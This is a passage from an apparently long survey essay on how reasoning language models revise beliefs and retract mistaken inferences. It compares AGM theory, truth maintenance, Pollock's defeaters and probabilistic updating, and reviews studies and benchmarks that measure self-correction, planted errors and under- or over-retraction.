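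This result is impressive because it achieves most of AGM contraction in linear time. But the rules belong to the agent's program, and the agent never revises them. Suppose one rule wrongly derives an area of 170 from the measurements. To give up the 170, the agent must give up the measurements. In the version of the algorithm that also removes beliefs left without any justification, the agent then loses the perimeter and the skirting too. The faulty rule remains, so the agent will derive 170 again as soon as someone remeasures the hall. Such a resource-bounded agent can be slow to see what its beliefs imply, but it has no way to represent that it made a bad inference.

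### Treating each step as an assumption

The hall example avoided this problem by giving S1 the extra premise A1, "the multiplication in S1 is right". When the model withdraws A1, the 170 loses its support and the measurements stay. Doyle mentions a more general version, in which reasons are nodes that other reasons can support or defeat. The model could then withdraw the link from the measurements to the 170 directly. Either way, the model can also handle the fallacy about the quote, since it can withdraw a link whether or not the link's conclusion contradicts anything.

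The same device works in AGM theory. If the belief base contains m, A1 and the conditional (m ∧ A1) → a, and the logic excludes arithmetic, then the area of 170 is derived rather than basic. Revising by ¬A1 removes the area and keeps the measurements. The two theories therefore disagree less than they first appear to. An AGM reasoner can revise its own inferences if it treats their soundness as a fact about the world, but it has to give up some of the logic that the theory was supposed to idealise.

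Recording an agent's reasons is not enough to cover a mistaken inference. *Revisable Justified Belief* (Baltag, Renne and Smets, 2015) starts from a logic closely related to AGM revision and attaches to each belief a term that shows, step by step, how the agent derived it. The theorems of the new logic correspond exactly to those of the original, in which the agent knows every logical truth. The terms therefore describe how a sound reasoner reaches its beliefs. To cover a mistake, the record must allow for a step that the agent took but should not have taken.

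Getting from "m and A1" to "the area is 170" is also an inference, so one could demand a further assumption that this inference is sound, then another for that one, and so on. A truth maintenance system can sensibly stop this regress at the last step, because a program carries out that step by following links, and programs rarely get this wrong. The more practical difficulty is that somebody must attach an assumption to every step that might fail, including steps the model took without writing them down.

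Assuming by default that each step is sound also hides how doubt accumulates. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A truth maintenance system that accepts each step by default will mark the final conclusion as believed, just as it would a conclusion that took one step.

### Evidence against the link

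The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways of defeating a piece of reasoning. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, while an undercutting defeater attacks the connection between the premises and the conclusion. *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, by Pollock and Gillies, illustrates undercutting with someone who concludes that an object is red because it looks red. If she learns that a red light is shining on it, she loses her reason for this conclusion but gains no reason to think the object isn't red, since red things look red in red light too.

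The example is also an argument against the Vacuity postulate. The news about the light is consistent with everything she believed, so Vacuity requires her to add it and drop nothing. But she should stop believing that the object is red unless she has another reason to believe it. Pollock and Gillies conclude that a set of beliefs doesn't contain enough information to determine how it should change. A reasoner also needs the arguments behind the beliefs and their strengths.

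The distinction between undercutters and rebutters separates two situations that "S1 is wrong" could describe. If the model notices that it dropped a digit while multiplying, it has an undercutter. It should then suspend judgment on the area rather than conclude that the area is not 170, because a faulty calculation can still give the right number. Once it redoes the calculation carefully and gets 180, it has a rebutter as well. If it has instead done the calculation twice, got two different answers and trusts both attempts equally, each answer rebuts the other, and Pollock and Gillies would have it believe neither until it has a reason to favor one.

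Their theory does not apply directly to multiplication. They class deductive steps as non-defeasible, so these steps have no defeaters of either kind. They also define an argument as a chain of steps that each fit an accepted pattern of reasoning. "12 by 15, so 170" fits no such pattern, so by their definition it doesn't count as an argument, even a bad one.

*Pollock's Conception of Defeasible Reasoning and the Criticism of Arguments* (2020) presents this limit as a dilemma. Either the theory covers only a restricted class of arguments, or it must count deductive arguments as defeasible, which may leave no non-defeasible arguments. The dilemma looks less serious if we separate a deduction from an attempt to carry it out. No evidence can undercut the step from 12 × 15 to 180, but the model's reason for believing the 170 is that its working produced that figure. This reason is much like testimony,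 which Pollock and Gillies already treat as defeasible. Finding a dropped digit undercuts it, just as learning that a witness has poor eyesight undercuts their report. On this view, A1 is the assumption that the working was reliable this time.

Pollock and Gillies call a belief justified if it is undefeated given the reasoning the agent has done so far, and warranted if it would be undefeated after all possible reasoning. Justified beliefs can contain undiscovered contradictions, and Pollock and Gillies doubt that any mathematical theory describes how they change. AGM theory makes sense, if at all, only for warranted beliefs. Finding a mistake in one's own inference changes which beliefs are justified but not which are warranted, so AGM theory doesn't describe the correction. Levi's reading gives the same result.

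Their treatment of strength is less convincing for long traces. They assign an argument the strength of its weakest part, so a chain of 100 steps, each with a strength of 0.99, also has a strength of 0.99. These strengths need not be probabilities, but a model deciding whether to recheck its work needs to account for the fact that a longer chain is more likely to contain a slip.

### Degrees of belief

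Probability can represent accumulating doubt, and it might let a model withdraw a conclusion without keeping a record of reasons. The standard rule for learning from evidence is conditioning. On learning e, the reasoner replaces its probability for each claim h with

P(h | e) = P(h ∧ e) / P(e).

This rule cannot lower a probability of 1. If P(h) = 1, then P(h ∧ e) = P(e), so the new probability of h is 1 whatever e is. The rule also makes e certain. A model that conditioned on "the area is 170" could never lower its confidence in that figure, and it could not condition on "the area is 180", because that would mean dividing by zero.

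The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that changes a probability without making anything certain. If some experience moves the probability of a to q, then

P_new(h) = P(h | a) · q + P(h | ¬a) · (1 − q).

Suppose the model is 95% confident in the 170 and a recheck reduces this to 2%. With some illustrative conditional probabilities, the rule gives these results for three later claims:

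| Claim | Probability if the area is 170 | Probability if it is not | Before the recheck | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skirting costs £108 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| The total is £618 | 98% | 1% | 93% | 3% |
| The total is under £700 | 99% | 97% | 99% | 97% |

Confidence in the total falls with confidence in the area, confidence in the skirting doesn't change, and the budget verdict stays probable because the quote supports it whether or not the area is right. Jeffrey's rule produces the same pattern as truth maintenance, without a list of justifications. But the two columns of conditional probabilities contain the same information about what depends on what, and somebody has to supply them. The rule also assumes that the recheck leaves them unchanged. If the recheck showed that the model had been multiplying carelessly throughout, its confidence in the skirting should fall too.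 A reasoner that was certain of a to begin with can't use the rule, because P(h | ¬a) is then undefined.

A deeper obstacle is the closure problem in another form. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. By the same law, a model that is certain of the hall's measurements must give the 170 a probability of zero, so the 95% in the example was already irrational.

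Garrabrant and colleagues offer a theory for reasoners that cannot see all the consequences of what they know. The reasoner assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises it daily. The theory treats these probabilities as market prices, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A slow deductive process outputs theorems, and the reasoner tries to price sentences accurately before their proofs arrive. Its prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

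A logical inductor relies on pressure from traders, rather than stored justifications, to link related claims. For example, "12 × 15 = 170" and "12 × 15 × 3 = 510" are equivalent, so their shares always pay the same. Suppose both cost 90 cents, and a recheck drives the first down to 5 cents while the second stays at 90. A trader can then sell the second, buy the first and keep 85 cents with no risk. A market that kept leaving such gaps would lose without limit, so a logical inductor must learn to move the prices of related claims together.

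The paper derives many properties of good mathematical judgement from this one criterion. For instance, if later digits of π are hard to predict, the reasoner learns to give a probability of about 10% to each claim that a distant digit is a 7. The paper also constructs an algorithm that meets the criterion, though Garrabrant and colleagues call it impractical. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. A single trace that leaves the £510 uncorrected loses the market a finite sum, which the criterion permits.

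A second limitation matters more for retraction. The deductive process, by definition, only adds sentences, so the theory covers guesses made before a proof but not a proof that turns out to be wrong. If a model's own working served as the deductive process, the 170 would be added as a theorem and never removed. The model would instead have to treat its working as evidence and learn from experience how often a multiplication like the one in S1 comes out right. This is the testimony view with a numerical estimate of reliability added.

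### What would count as a model's beliefs

All these theories assume a reasoner with beliefs. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) questions whether language models have beliefs of the right kind. The paper is about model editing, which means changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. Researchers commonly describe this as belief revision.

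Hase and colleagues raise several doubts about that description. A model trained on text by many authors may simulate people with different beliefs and have none of its own. It may be more like a database, in which case any inconsistency is the fault of whoever built it. Even if it has beliefs, it can express its confidence in two ways. It can assign 80% probability to the words "Cowboy Carter" as an album title, or it can be nearly certain to write "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". Editing one may leave the other unchanged. They add that training a model to be truthful may give it beliefs of its own, but nobody knows to what extent.

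They also ran an experiment in which they knew exactly what the right revision was. They generated a 204-million-token corpus about people and things, in which some facts made others more likely, such as where someone studied and what job they had. They trained a small model with 83 million parameters on this corpus, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to supply the correct probabilities after each edit. When an edit should also have changed a second fact about the same subject, the small model gave the edited fact correctly 100% of the time but kept the old second fact. For example, it learned a person's new place of study but kept their old occupation. Its accuracy on the second fact fell from 97% to 1%.

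This is almost purely under-retraction, but it is weak evidence about reasoning traces. The edit changed the weights by fine-tuning on a single statement, without a source or argument, whereas a model that corrects itself in a trace has the correction and the surrounding working in its context. The model was also tiny, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger one might do better. They did not test arithmetic errors either, and they suggest in a footnote that one might reasonably not require any belief revision process to handle an edit such as 2 + 2 = 5. That seems fair for an edit that installs a falsehood, but the hall example needs one that replaces a falsehood with the truth.

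A standard for retraction doesn't need to settle whether a model believes what it writes. It can apply to the commitments in the trace, much as Levi applied AGM theory to a person's commitments. If a model writes that the area is 180 and then reports a total of £618, its text is faulty whether or not the model believes either figure. The drawback is that a trace can meet the standard even when the model's answer depends on something the trace doesn't show, as Kambhampati and colleagues warned.

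### What each theory can require of a reasoning model

AGM theory works best as a test of the model's final claims. It can require the claims the model still holds when it answers to be consistent, so that it doesn't report an area of 180 alongside tiles at £510. If the logic leaves out arithmetic and the base includes assumptions like A1, it can also require the model to keep the measurements and the skirting. It cannot guide the repair while the contradiction remains, because the belief set then contains every sentence.

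Truth maintenance can require the model to retract more, and to do so earlier. As soon as the model withdraws the link behind S1, it must also retract the £510 and the £618, even if it never works out the right figures or meets a contradiction. Pollock's distinction applies until the model finishes the new sum. During that time, the model should not rely on the area being 170 or on its being something else. A model that writes "that was wrong, so it must be less" has broken this rule.

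The graded theories also require a model not to treat unchecked working as certain, even before any error comes to light. A model that keeps some doubt about each step can focus its rechecking on steps that are both doubtful and important to what follows, but it should not recheck forever. Hase and colleagues point out that an agent that pursues coherence without limit has no time left to do anything else.

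If the model never doubts S1, it cannot violate the requirements about what to do after a withdrawal. Full logical closure is the only standard that an unnoticed error violates no matter how carefully the model worked, and no finite reasoner meets that standard.

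## Do reasoning models notice their errors and withdraw them?

A reasoning model has to doubt a step before it can retract the conclusions built on it. If it wrongly writes 170 for the area of the hall and never looks at that figure again, neither a record of dependencies nor a way of erasing text will help. How useful these methods are depends on how often the model doubts a step without prompting, and on whether the steps it doubts are actually wrong.

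Nearly all the models in the experiments below came out in 2024 or 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well notice more of their own errors.

### Changes of mind in ordinary traces

Models often reach an answer and then go on reasoning. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what this extra reasoning achieves. They ran eight models from 2025, ranging from 7 billion parameters to 685 billion (DeepSeek-R1-0528), on five sets of mathematics problems and collected 3,427 traces from each. Another language model marked every line that stated an answer, and a program checked whether each answer was right. More than 90% of the time, the next answer confirmed the one before it. Usually, fewer than 2% of these later answers corrected a wrong one. The reasoning after the first answer took up 17–48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

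The 2% figure understates how well the models correct errors, because most first answers were already right. A fairer measure is how often a right answer follows a wrong one. Kang and colleagues measured this in two older models, Llama 3.1-8B (July 2024) and Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024), after fine-tuning them on reasoning traces. The rate was only 4–6%, and it was about the same whether all or none of the training traces contained a successful correction. The method also misses any correction made before the first answer. If a model fixed the area of the hall before working out a total, it would appear to have solved the problem correctly the first time.

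One experiment directly tested the effect of reasoning after an answer by stopping Qwen3-8B (April 2025) as soon as it stated one. Accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the model used 30% fewer tokens. The later reasoning therefore added about four percentage points, or slightly less if the program that detected answers sometimes stopped the model too soon. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, although they needed it more on the hard ones.

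In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) looked for changes of mind at any point in more than a million reasoning traces. Most traces came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from September 2024 that they trained by reinforcement learning on crossword clues, mathematics and a sliding-block puzzle called Rush Hour. GPT-4o judged that only 6.3% of all traces contained a shift, meaning a cue such as "wait" together with a real change of approach. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 2.6% of its traces with a shift and 16.4% of those without.

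That gap is misleading because about five-sixths of the traces with a shift came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. The results for each task look quite different.

| Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without | Difference when comparing attempts at the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% | +3.3 points, not statistically significant |
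| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% | −8.3 points |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | About zero |

In mathematics, comparing attempts at the same problem shrinks the 18-point gap to 8 points, because models change approach more often on hard problems and also get more of them wrong. The remaining gap could arise even if changing approach does no harm, since a model has more reason to change approach when an attempt is going badly.

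The larger models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and GPT-4o (May 2024), also shifted rarely on the mathematics problems and were usually less accurate when they did. The evidence on DeepSeek-R1 is weak, though. The paper gives its shift rate as no more than 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another. Also, only 54% of DeepSeek-R1's traces without a shift were correct, on a benchmark where the best models exceed 95%, so the set-up may have kept it from reasoning normally.

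Forcing a model to reconsider gives clearer evidence of how reconsidering affects its accuracy. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro queried Qwen2.5-1.5B again and told it to wait and reconsider, its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. By their counts, it corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose only because two-thirds of its original answers were wrong. At the same rates, a model that started at 90% would fall to about 72%.

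A forced second look is therefore useful only with some way of choosing when to take it. The gains were larger where the model had been most uncertain, as measured by the average entropy of its next-token probabilities,

H = −Σ p log p,

which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. The model's own shifts did not become reliably helpful at high entropy. A program that watches these probabilities might thus be a better trigger than waiting for the model to write "wait".

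Cui and Ye (2026) found in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* that a model that reasons without writing was more accurate when it switched answers during its reasoning. The model, Huginn-0125 (early 2025), has 3.5 billion parameters and passes its internal state through the same block of layers many times. Its output layers can read an answer from the state after any pass, so Cui and Ye tracked the leading choice through 30 passes on each of 260 multiple-choice questions. They counted a reversal when one choice led for at least three passes and another later led for at least three and became the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases, and accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the rest.

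In 72% of reversals, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. For example, when asked what starfish are classified as, it first favoured "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm". But only 52% of reversals ended on the right answer. If the 34% gain in accuracy is relative, the model was right about 39% of the time when it did not reverse. The result is also a correlation from one small model, and the study did not compare repeated attempts at the same question.

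The two studies probably disagree because they count different events. Huginn can drop an early leaning without having written any text that would pull it back to that leaning. When a model shifts in a written trace, it has already committed to an approach, often one that is failing.

### Errors that researchers plant

Planting an error makes it easier to establish cause, because the researcher decides which traces contain one. Yang, Lee and colleagues (*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, 2025) began the trace with bad reasoning and let the model continue. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, 2026) altered correct traces that the models had written. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (*Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, 2025) changed one number or operator in a short solution. Phan, Nguyen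 and colleagues (*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, 2026) had GPT-5 write an opening passage containing an error such as 3 + 4 = 6.

| Study | Models | Planted text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | R1-Distill (7 to 70 billion parameters), s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, all from early 2025 | Bad reasoning at the start, up to a complete solution | Accuracy fell by as much as 92% of its original level |
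| von Recum and colleagues | Nine open-weight reasoning models (1.5 to 32 billion), first half of 2025 | Usually one disturbed step in the model's own correct trace | Almost complete recovery, weakest in the smallest model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, September 2024, not a reasoning model | One wrong number or operator | Accuracy fell by 15 to 57 points |
| Phan and colleagues | Three R1-Distill models (January 2025) and Qwen3-4B (April 2025) | An arithmetic slip in the opening passage | Most final answers to school-level problems were right |

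The amount of bad text explains much of this range. Some of the openings that Yang and colleagues used solved a completely different problem. When asked, the larger models could nearly always tell that such a passage didn't address the question, but when the same passage began their own traces, they mostly carried on with it. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model and found that it had followed the irrelevant thought in 28. In 29 of the 30 it had questioned itself at least once, but only about details of the wrong problem. Self-questioning was evidently not enough when the model didn't ask whether it was solving the right problem. When the irrelevant passage was short, larger models did worse than smaller ones.

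Openings that attempted the right problem but got it wrong are closer to the hall example. All the models struggled to recognise these openings as wrong, even when asked. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the opening helped, but accuracy was still only about half what the models achieved from a clean start.

Newer models are better at finding errors when asked. On a test of locating the first wrong step in somebody else's solution, o3 (April 2025) scored between 64% and 92% on the five tasks that von Recum and colleagues report, compared with 17% to 62% for GPT-4 (March 2023). The models in this test were asked to look for an error, whereas a model working alone has to raise the question itself.

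The high recovery rates in the main experiment come from favourable conditions. The reasoning before the disturbed step was usually sound, so the model had something to return to, and the test included only problems that every model had already solved. Recovery also took extra reasoning. A false step lengthened the traces of eight models by 9–32% on average and made those of Phi-4-reasoning-plus almost five times as long.

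Doubt seems to help models recover. In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning, and the share rose sharply just after a false step. When another model paraphrased the trace so far, it kept the content but removed much of the hedging, and the share stayed below 8% afterwards. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other disturbance, although it made nothing in the trace false. It may have changed more than the level of doubt, so this experiment doesn't show that the loss of doubt caused the drop. Appending "Wait" is a more direct test. It raised recovery by less than one point after a false step on logic problems, where there was little room to improve, and by 7 to 21 points after an unrelated passage.

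Studies differ on whether early or late errors do more damage. Zhang and colleagues found that a wrong number in a four-step solution lowered accuracy by 15 points at step two, 30 at step three and 52 at step four. These exact figures are doubtful, since an appendix to their paper gives losses of 60 to 62 points at all three positions. In the longer traces studied by von Recum and colleagues, early disturbances did more damage. Both results can hold because the last of four steps usually states the answer, which leaves no later step for catching an error. Measurements by Kang and colleagues show that a long trace has often stated a correct answer well before its end, so that answer is already there to counter a false step near the end.

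A model can recover from an error without visibly retracting it. When Phan and colleagues planted an error in the reasoning trace, R1-Distill models openly corrected it in fewer than 6% of school-level problems. In another 55–78%, the trace carried the error through to a wrong conclusion, but the model still gave the right final answer. Qwen3-4B openly corrected itself more often, in 43% of the school-level problems and 82% of a harder set. The silent corrections continued when the researchers hid the question, so the models weren't just solving the problem again from the beginning.

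In the hall example, if the model corrected its error silently, the trace would still end with £618 even though the answer was £648. The user would get the right figure, but the model would have under-retracted in the trace. A program that builds its dependency map from the trace would find no withdrawal to act on.

### Why a model's own errors are harder to catch

Silent correction becomes rare when the error is the model's own. In tests by Phan and colleagues on school-level problems without planted errors, when R1-8B reached a wrong conclusion, it went on to give the right final answer only about 11% of the time. The other models did so even less often.

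One likely reason is that a model's own error seemed plausible to it when it wrote it. If it misread the question, it will probably misread it again when it checks. A slip written by GPT-5 doesn't come from the model's own misunderstanding, so the model is more likely to notice it when continuing from it.

Researchers also tend to plant errors in problems that the model can solve, while its own errors cluster in problems that it finds hard. Traces that end with a wrong conclusion exclude the errors that the model fixed midway, leaving only those where any checking failed. Comparing planted errors with surviving natural ones therefore exaggerates the difference, though nobody knows by how much.

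*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) shows that telling a model about its error may not be enough to stop it from repeating the error. Eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both 2025), were asked to write new trick questions of the kind psychologists use to test whether people think past their first intuition. Other models judged the questions. The eight models then had to explain why their rejected questions had failed and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the failed retries had the same kind of fault as the original. The models were reflecting between separate attempts, which may work differently from reflection inside a trace.

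The slip in S1 falls between the two kinds of error. The model made it, but the problem is easy, and a model that multiplies 12 by 15 again will probably get 180. A planted slip is a fair stand-in for that kind of mistake but a poor one for a misreading of the problem, such as taking the 15 m for the perimeter, because the model may repeat the misreading every time it checks.

### The internal signal behind a retraction

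A model can fail to retract an answer even when it has the knowledge to reject it. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied such cases in three models from 2024, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo 2 7B. For instance, they asked for a politician born in New York City. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they kept the case only if the same model, asked separately, gave facts about Clinton that ruled the answer out. They then had the model continue from its wrong answer. The models retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these answers. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models because those models retract often but also explore alternatives needlessly.

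Yang and Jia trained linear probes to see what separated the retracted answers from the rest. These are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally for each token). The probes were trained on unrelated questions to distinguish true answers from false ones. On the models' own answers, they were poor at predicting whether an answer was true and much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. Yang and Jia describe the probes' output as the model's belief at that moment, which can differ from the answer the model gives when asked separately.

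They then changed this signal to find out whether it causes retraction. With h⁺ as the average activations after correct answers and h⁻ as the average after incorrect ones, they computed

v = h⁺ − h⁻, and replaced h with h ± αv

at the last token of the answer, where α sets the strength of the change. Subtracting v made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, while adding it brought retraction close to zero. This is good evidence of a causal link, since the direction v came from data that had nothing to do with retraction.

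Part of the effect comes from whether the model keeps writing after its answer. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1-8B stopped immediately after its answer 74% of the time, which left it no chance to retract. With its belief in the answer lowered, it almost always continued, often by adding a detail such as the person's birthplace. Appending "is" to the answer raised the share of wrong answers it retracted from 26% to 57% on this set but had no effect on the other.

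Lowering belief makes a model retract more answers, but it doesn't help the model tell wrong answers from right ones. In the version with "is" added, Llama 3.1-8B retracted 97% of its wrong answers, but about half of the answers it retracted were right. Yang and Jia did better by using a separate probe to judge each answer and lowering belief only where needed. The model then retracted 74% of its wrong answers, and 81% of the answers it retracted were wrong. Fine-tuning did about as well overall, mainly by making the belief signal more accurate.

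Phan and colleagues found a related signal in reasoning models. They recorded activations while a model wrote a correct final answer, once after a trace with a planted slip and once after a sound trace. The average difference gave what they call the critique vector:

v = average of (h after a planted slip − h after a sound trace).

The tokens most strongly associated with this vector include "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly". Adding it to the activations of Qwen3-4B raised accuracy on school-level problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Here too, stronger criticism sometimes led the model to find fault with correct solutions.

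The vector helped much less with errors the models made themselves. On the 2024 AIME, it raised the accuracy of R1-32B from 63.3% to 66.7%, a gain of one problem out of 30. Phan and colleagues suggest that a signal learned from arithmetic slips helps little when a model lacks the knowledge to solve the problem.

### What models do with an undo button

Some of these failures might occur because it is hard to retract a claim in text, where the old claim stays in view. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a setting without that difficulty. In its Spatial-Gym environment, a model draws a path through a grid one move at a time, following rules such as passing through certain points and keeping coloured stones apart. In one version, the model can also undo its latest moves, which is the simplest form of chronological backtracking. Eight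 models, including GPT-OSS 120B (August 2025), OLMo 3.1 32B (December 2025) and Magistral Small (2025), attempted the same 500 puzzles with and without this option.

Without the undo option, the best model, GPT-OSS 120B, solved 16.0% of the puzzles, compared with 98% for people. When the option was available, the stronger models seldom backtracked. The typical GPT-OSS run had about 1.2 moves for each edge of the final path, while Magistral Small, one of the weaker models, had about 2.2. Weaker models that backtracked heavily gained between 1.1 and 2.7 points with the option, while GPT-OSS lost 5.8 points and OLMo 3.1 also did worse.

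Each model attempted the same puzzles with and without the option to backtrack, so the comparison measures the effect of offering that option rather than using it. GPT-OSS backtracked so rarely that its loss may come partly from the changed instructions and longer list of choices. The weaker models' gains may be partly chance, since 1.1 points is only five or six puzzles. Kaesberg and colleagues suspect that training rewards confident answers, which discourages strong models from backtracking, but they did not test this.

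GPT-OSS used the undo option to get out of dead ends, but it usually left broken rules uncorrected. With the option, it reached the end of the path in 94% of puzzles, up from 85%. A dead end is obvious because the list of legal moves runs out, whereas the program doesn't check for broken rules until the path is complete. In about 84% of the puzzles, GPT-OSS finished a path that broke at least one rule, even though it could have undone its moves at any point along the way.

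## After a withdrawal, do the right conclusions go and the right ones stay?

In several benchmarks, the model is told what has changed, so it doesn't have to notice an error or find its source. It only has to withdraw the conclusions that depended on the changed information and keep the others.

### Updating when needed and holding firm when not

An early test of this kind is Belief-R, which Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning*, based on a 1989 experiment on human reasoning. In one example, a model reads that if a student has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she does have an essay. It should conclude that she will study late. It then reads a third premise, which comes in two versions:

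- If the library stays open, she will study late there. The expected answer is now that she may or may not, since the library could be closed.
- If she has textbooks to read, she will study late there. The conclusion should stand, since textbooks are just another reason to go.

The library's opening hours add a requirement, while the textbooks offer an alternative, much as the quote does for S6 in the hall example. The benchmark has 1,074 questions where the model should update its conclusion and 670 where it should maintain it. A model under-retracts when it fails to update and over-retracts when it fails to maintain. Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models and found that those good at updating often did badly when no update was necessary, and that better prompting helped little.

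A fixed habit could produce such a trade-off. A model that always keeps its first conclusion gets every "maintain" question right and every "update" question wrong, and a model that always becomes unsure does the reverse. High accuracy on one set is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell the two cases apart.

The expected answers are also open to dispute. The question asks what necessarily follows from the premises, and in classical logic the conclusion that the student studies late follows in both versions, because adding a premise never cancels a valid inference. The Vacuity postulate also requires a reasoner to keep the conclusion, because the new premise contradicts nothing the reasoner already believes. Wilie and colleagues took their answers from a majority of human annotators, who read the library being open as an unstated condition. Most people would read it that way, but some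 of the failures to retract that Belief-R records may come from a literal reading of "necessarily".

*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) avoids this by editing the premises. A model answers a logic question, then answers again after one premise changes slightly. On 30 such episodes, the small model Qwen3-1.7B was right 66.7% of the time (20 answers) before the edit and 46.7% (14 answers) after it. Where the answer should have changed, it kept the old one in 60% of cases, which is under-retraction. The even smaller Qwen3-0.6B declined to commit itself almost every time. With so few episodes, the two accuracy figures illustrate the problem but don't measure it precisely.

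### The AGM postulates as test items

A postulate can be used as a test item once it predicts an answer. For example, if someone tells a model that the area of the hall is not 170 square metres, Extensionality predicts that rewording this correction will not change the model's answers.

*AGM-Bench* (2026) uses 2,400 synthetic scenarios of controlled logical complexity to test models on Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality and a postulate it calls Preservation, as well as Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for repeated revision. All seven models satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates, meaning they accepted new information and mostly avoided contradicting themselves, but they systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation.

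The Preservation failures are over-retraction, because Preservation in the benchmark means that unrelated beliefs stay stable. A model that learned about the area and then gave up the £108 for skirting would fail this test. This requirement is stricter than AGM theory, since amnesic revision satisfies all eight AGM postulates but also discards the skirting figure. Inclusion failures are harder to classify. *AGM-Bench* describes Inclusion as minimal change, but the standard postulate limits what a reasoner may add. Violating the standard postulate means adding an unsupported belief, which is neither over-retraction nor under-retraction.

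When the models had to revise more than once, they made both kinds of error. They kept information that a later message had retracted (under-retraction, or "belief inertia" in the benchmark's terms) and gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect (over-retraction, or "collateral damage"). A model can make both errors within one sequence, so neither too little revision nor too much fully describes the problem.

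The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better than ordinary chat models at a single revision but got worse faster as the revisions continued. Both date from early 2025, so the pattern may not hold for the models of late 2026. It may be partly explained by OpenAI's older models losing their earlier reasoning between turns by default. If the benchmark used that default for o3-mini, the model would have had its previous conclusions at each new turn but not the steps that led to them, and would have had to guess what each conclusion was based on.

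### Sequences of edits

*ReviseQA*, by Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, also tests repeated changes, with each turn adding or removing facts and rules. Models often failed to stay logically consistent. In He and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored only 16.1% on the raw text, but a scenario counted as correct only if the model got all seven edits right. If its errors were independent, GPT-4o would have needed about 77% accuracy per edit to reach that score. The score also doesn't show whether, after a fact was removed, the model kept a conclusion that had lost its only support or dropped one that another reason still supported.

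BeliefTrack, introduced by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, separates the cases better. It uses two puzzles in which a program can calculate exactly what a model should believe after every turn. In the first, the model sees triples of numbers labelled YES or NO according to a hidden rule, and after each one it lists the candidate rules that still fit. In the second, it reads instrument measurements from a faulty circuit and lists the faults that could explain them.

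Some problems include a correction to earlier evidence. Suppose the triple (3, 8, 1) is labeled YES. That rules out "the numbers are in ascending order" but fits "the sum is greater than 10", since the sum is 12. If a later message corrects the label to NO, the model has to put the ascending rule back on its list of possible rules and remove the sum rule. A model that leaves the ascending rule off the list has under-retracted, because it has kept the conclusion "the rule is not ascending order", which rested on the wrong label.

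Xu and colleagues measure three kinds of failure. In a failed update, the model gives the wrong list of candidates after a correction. In a failed stay, the model's list is wrong even though the evidence adds nothing new. In a failed isolation, the model is right when it sees only the evidence but wrong when someone adds an irrelevant remark, such as a confident assertion that a ruled-out answer is correct. A model that accepts the remark has dropped a well-supported conclusion, which is over-retraction. A failed stay is also over-retraction if the model readmits a candidate that the evidence has excluded, but if the model excludes a candidate without a reason, it is jumping to a conclusion.

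The table gives the failure rates of Qwen3.5-9B. The measure is strict, because a problem counts as failed if the model goes wrong in any of several runs.

| Version of the model | Rules: stay | Rules: update | Rules: isolation | Circuits: stay | Circuits: update | Circuits: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% | 43.2% | 62.7% | 95.4% |
| With instructions for tracking beliefs | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% | 47.4% | 63.5% | 81.4% |
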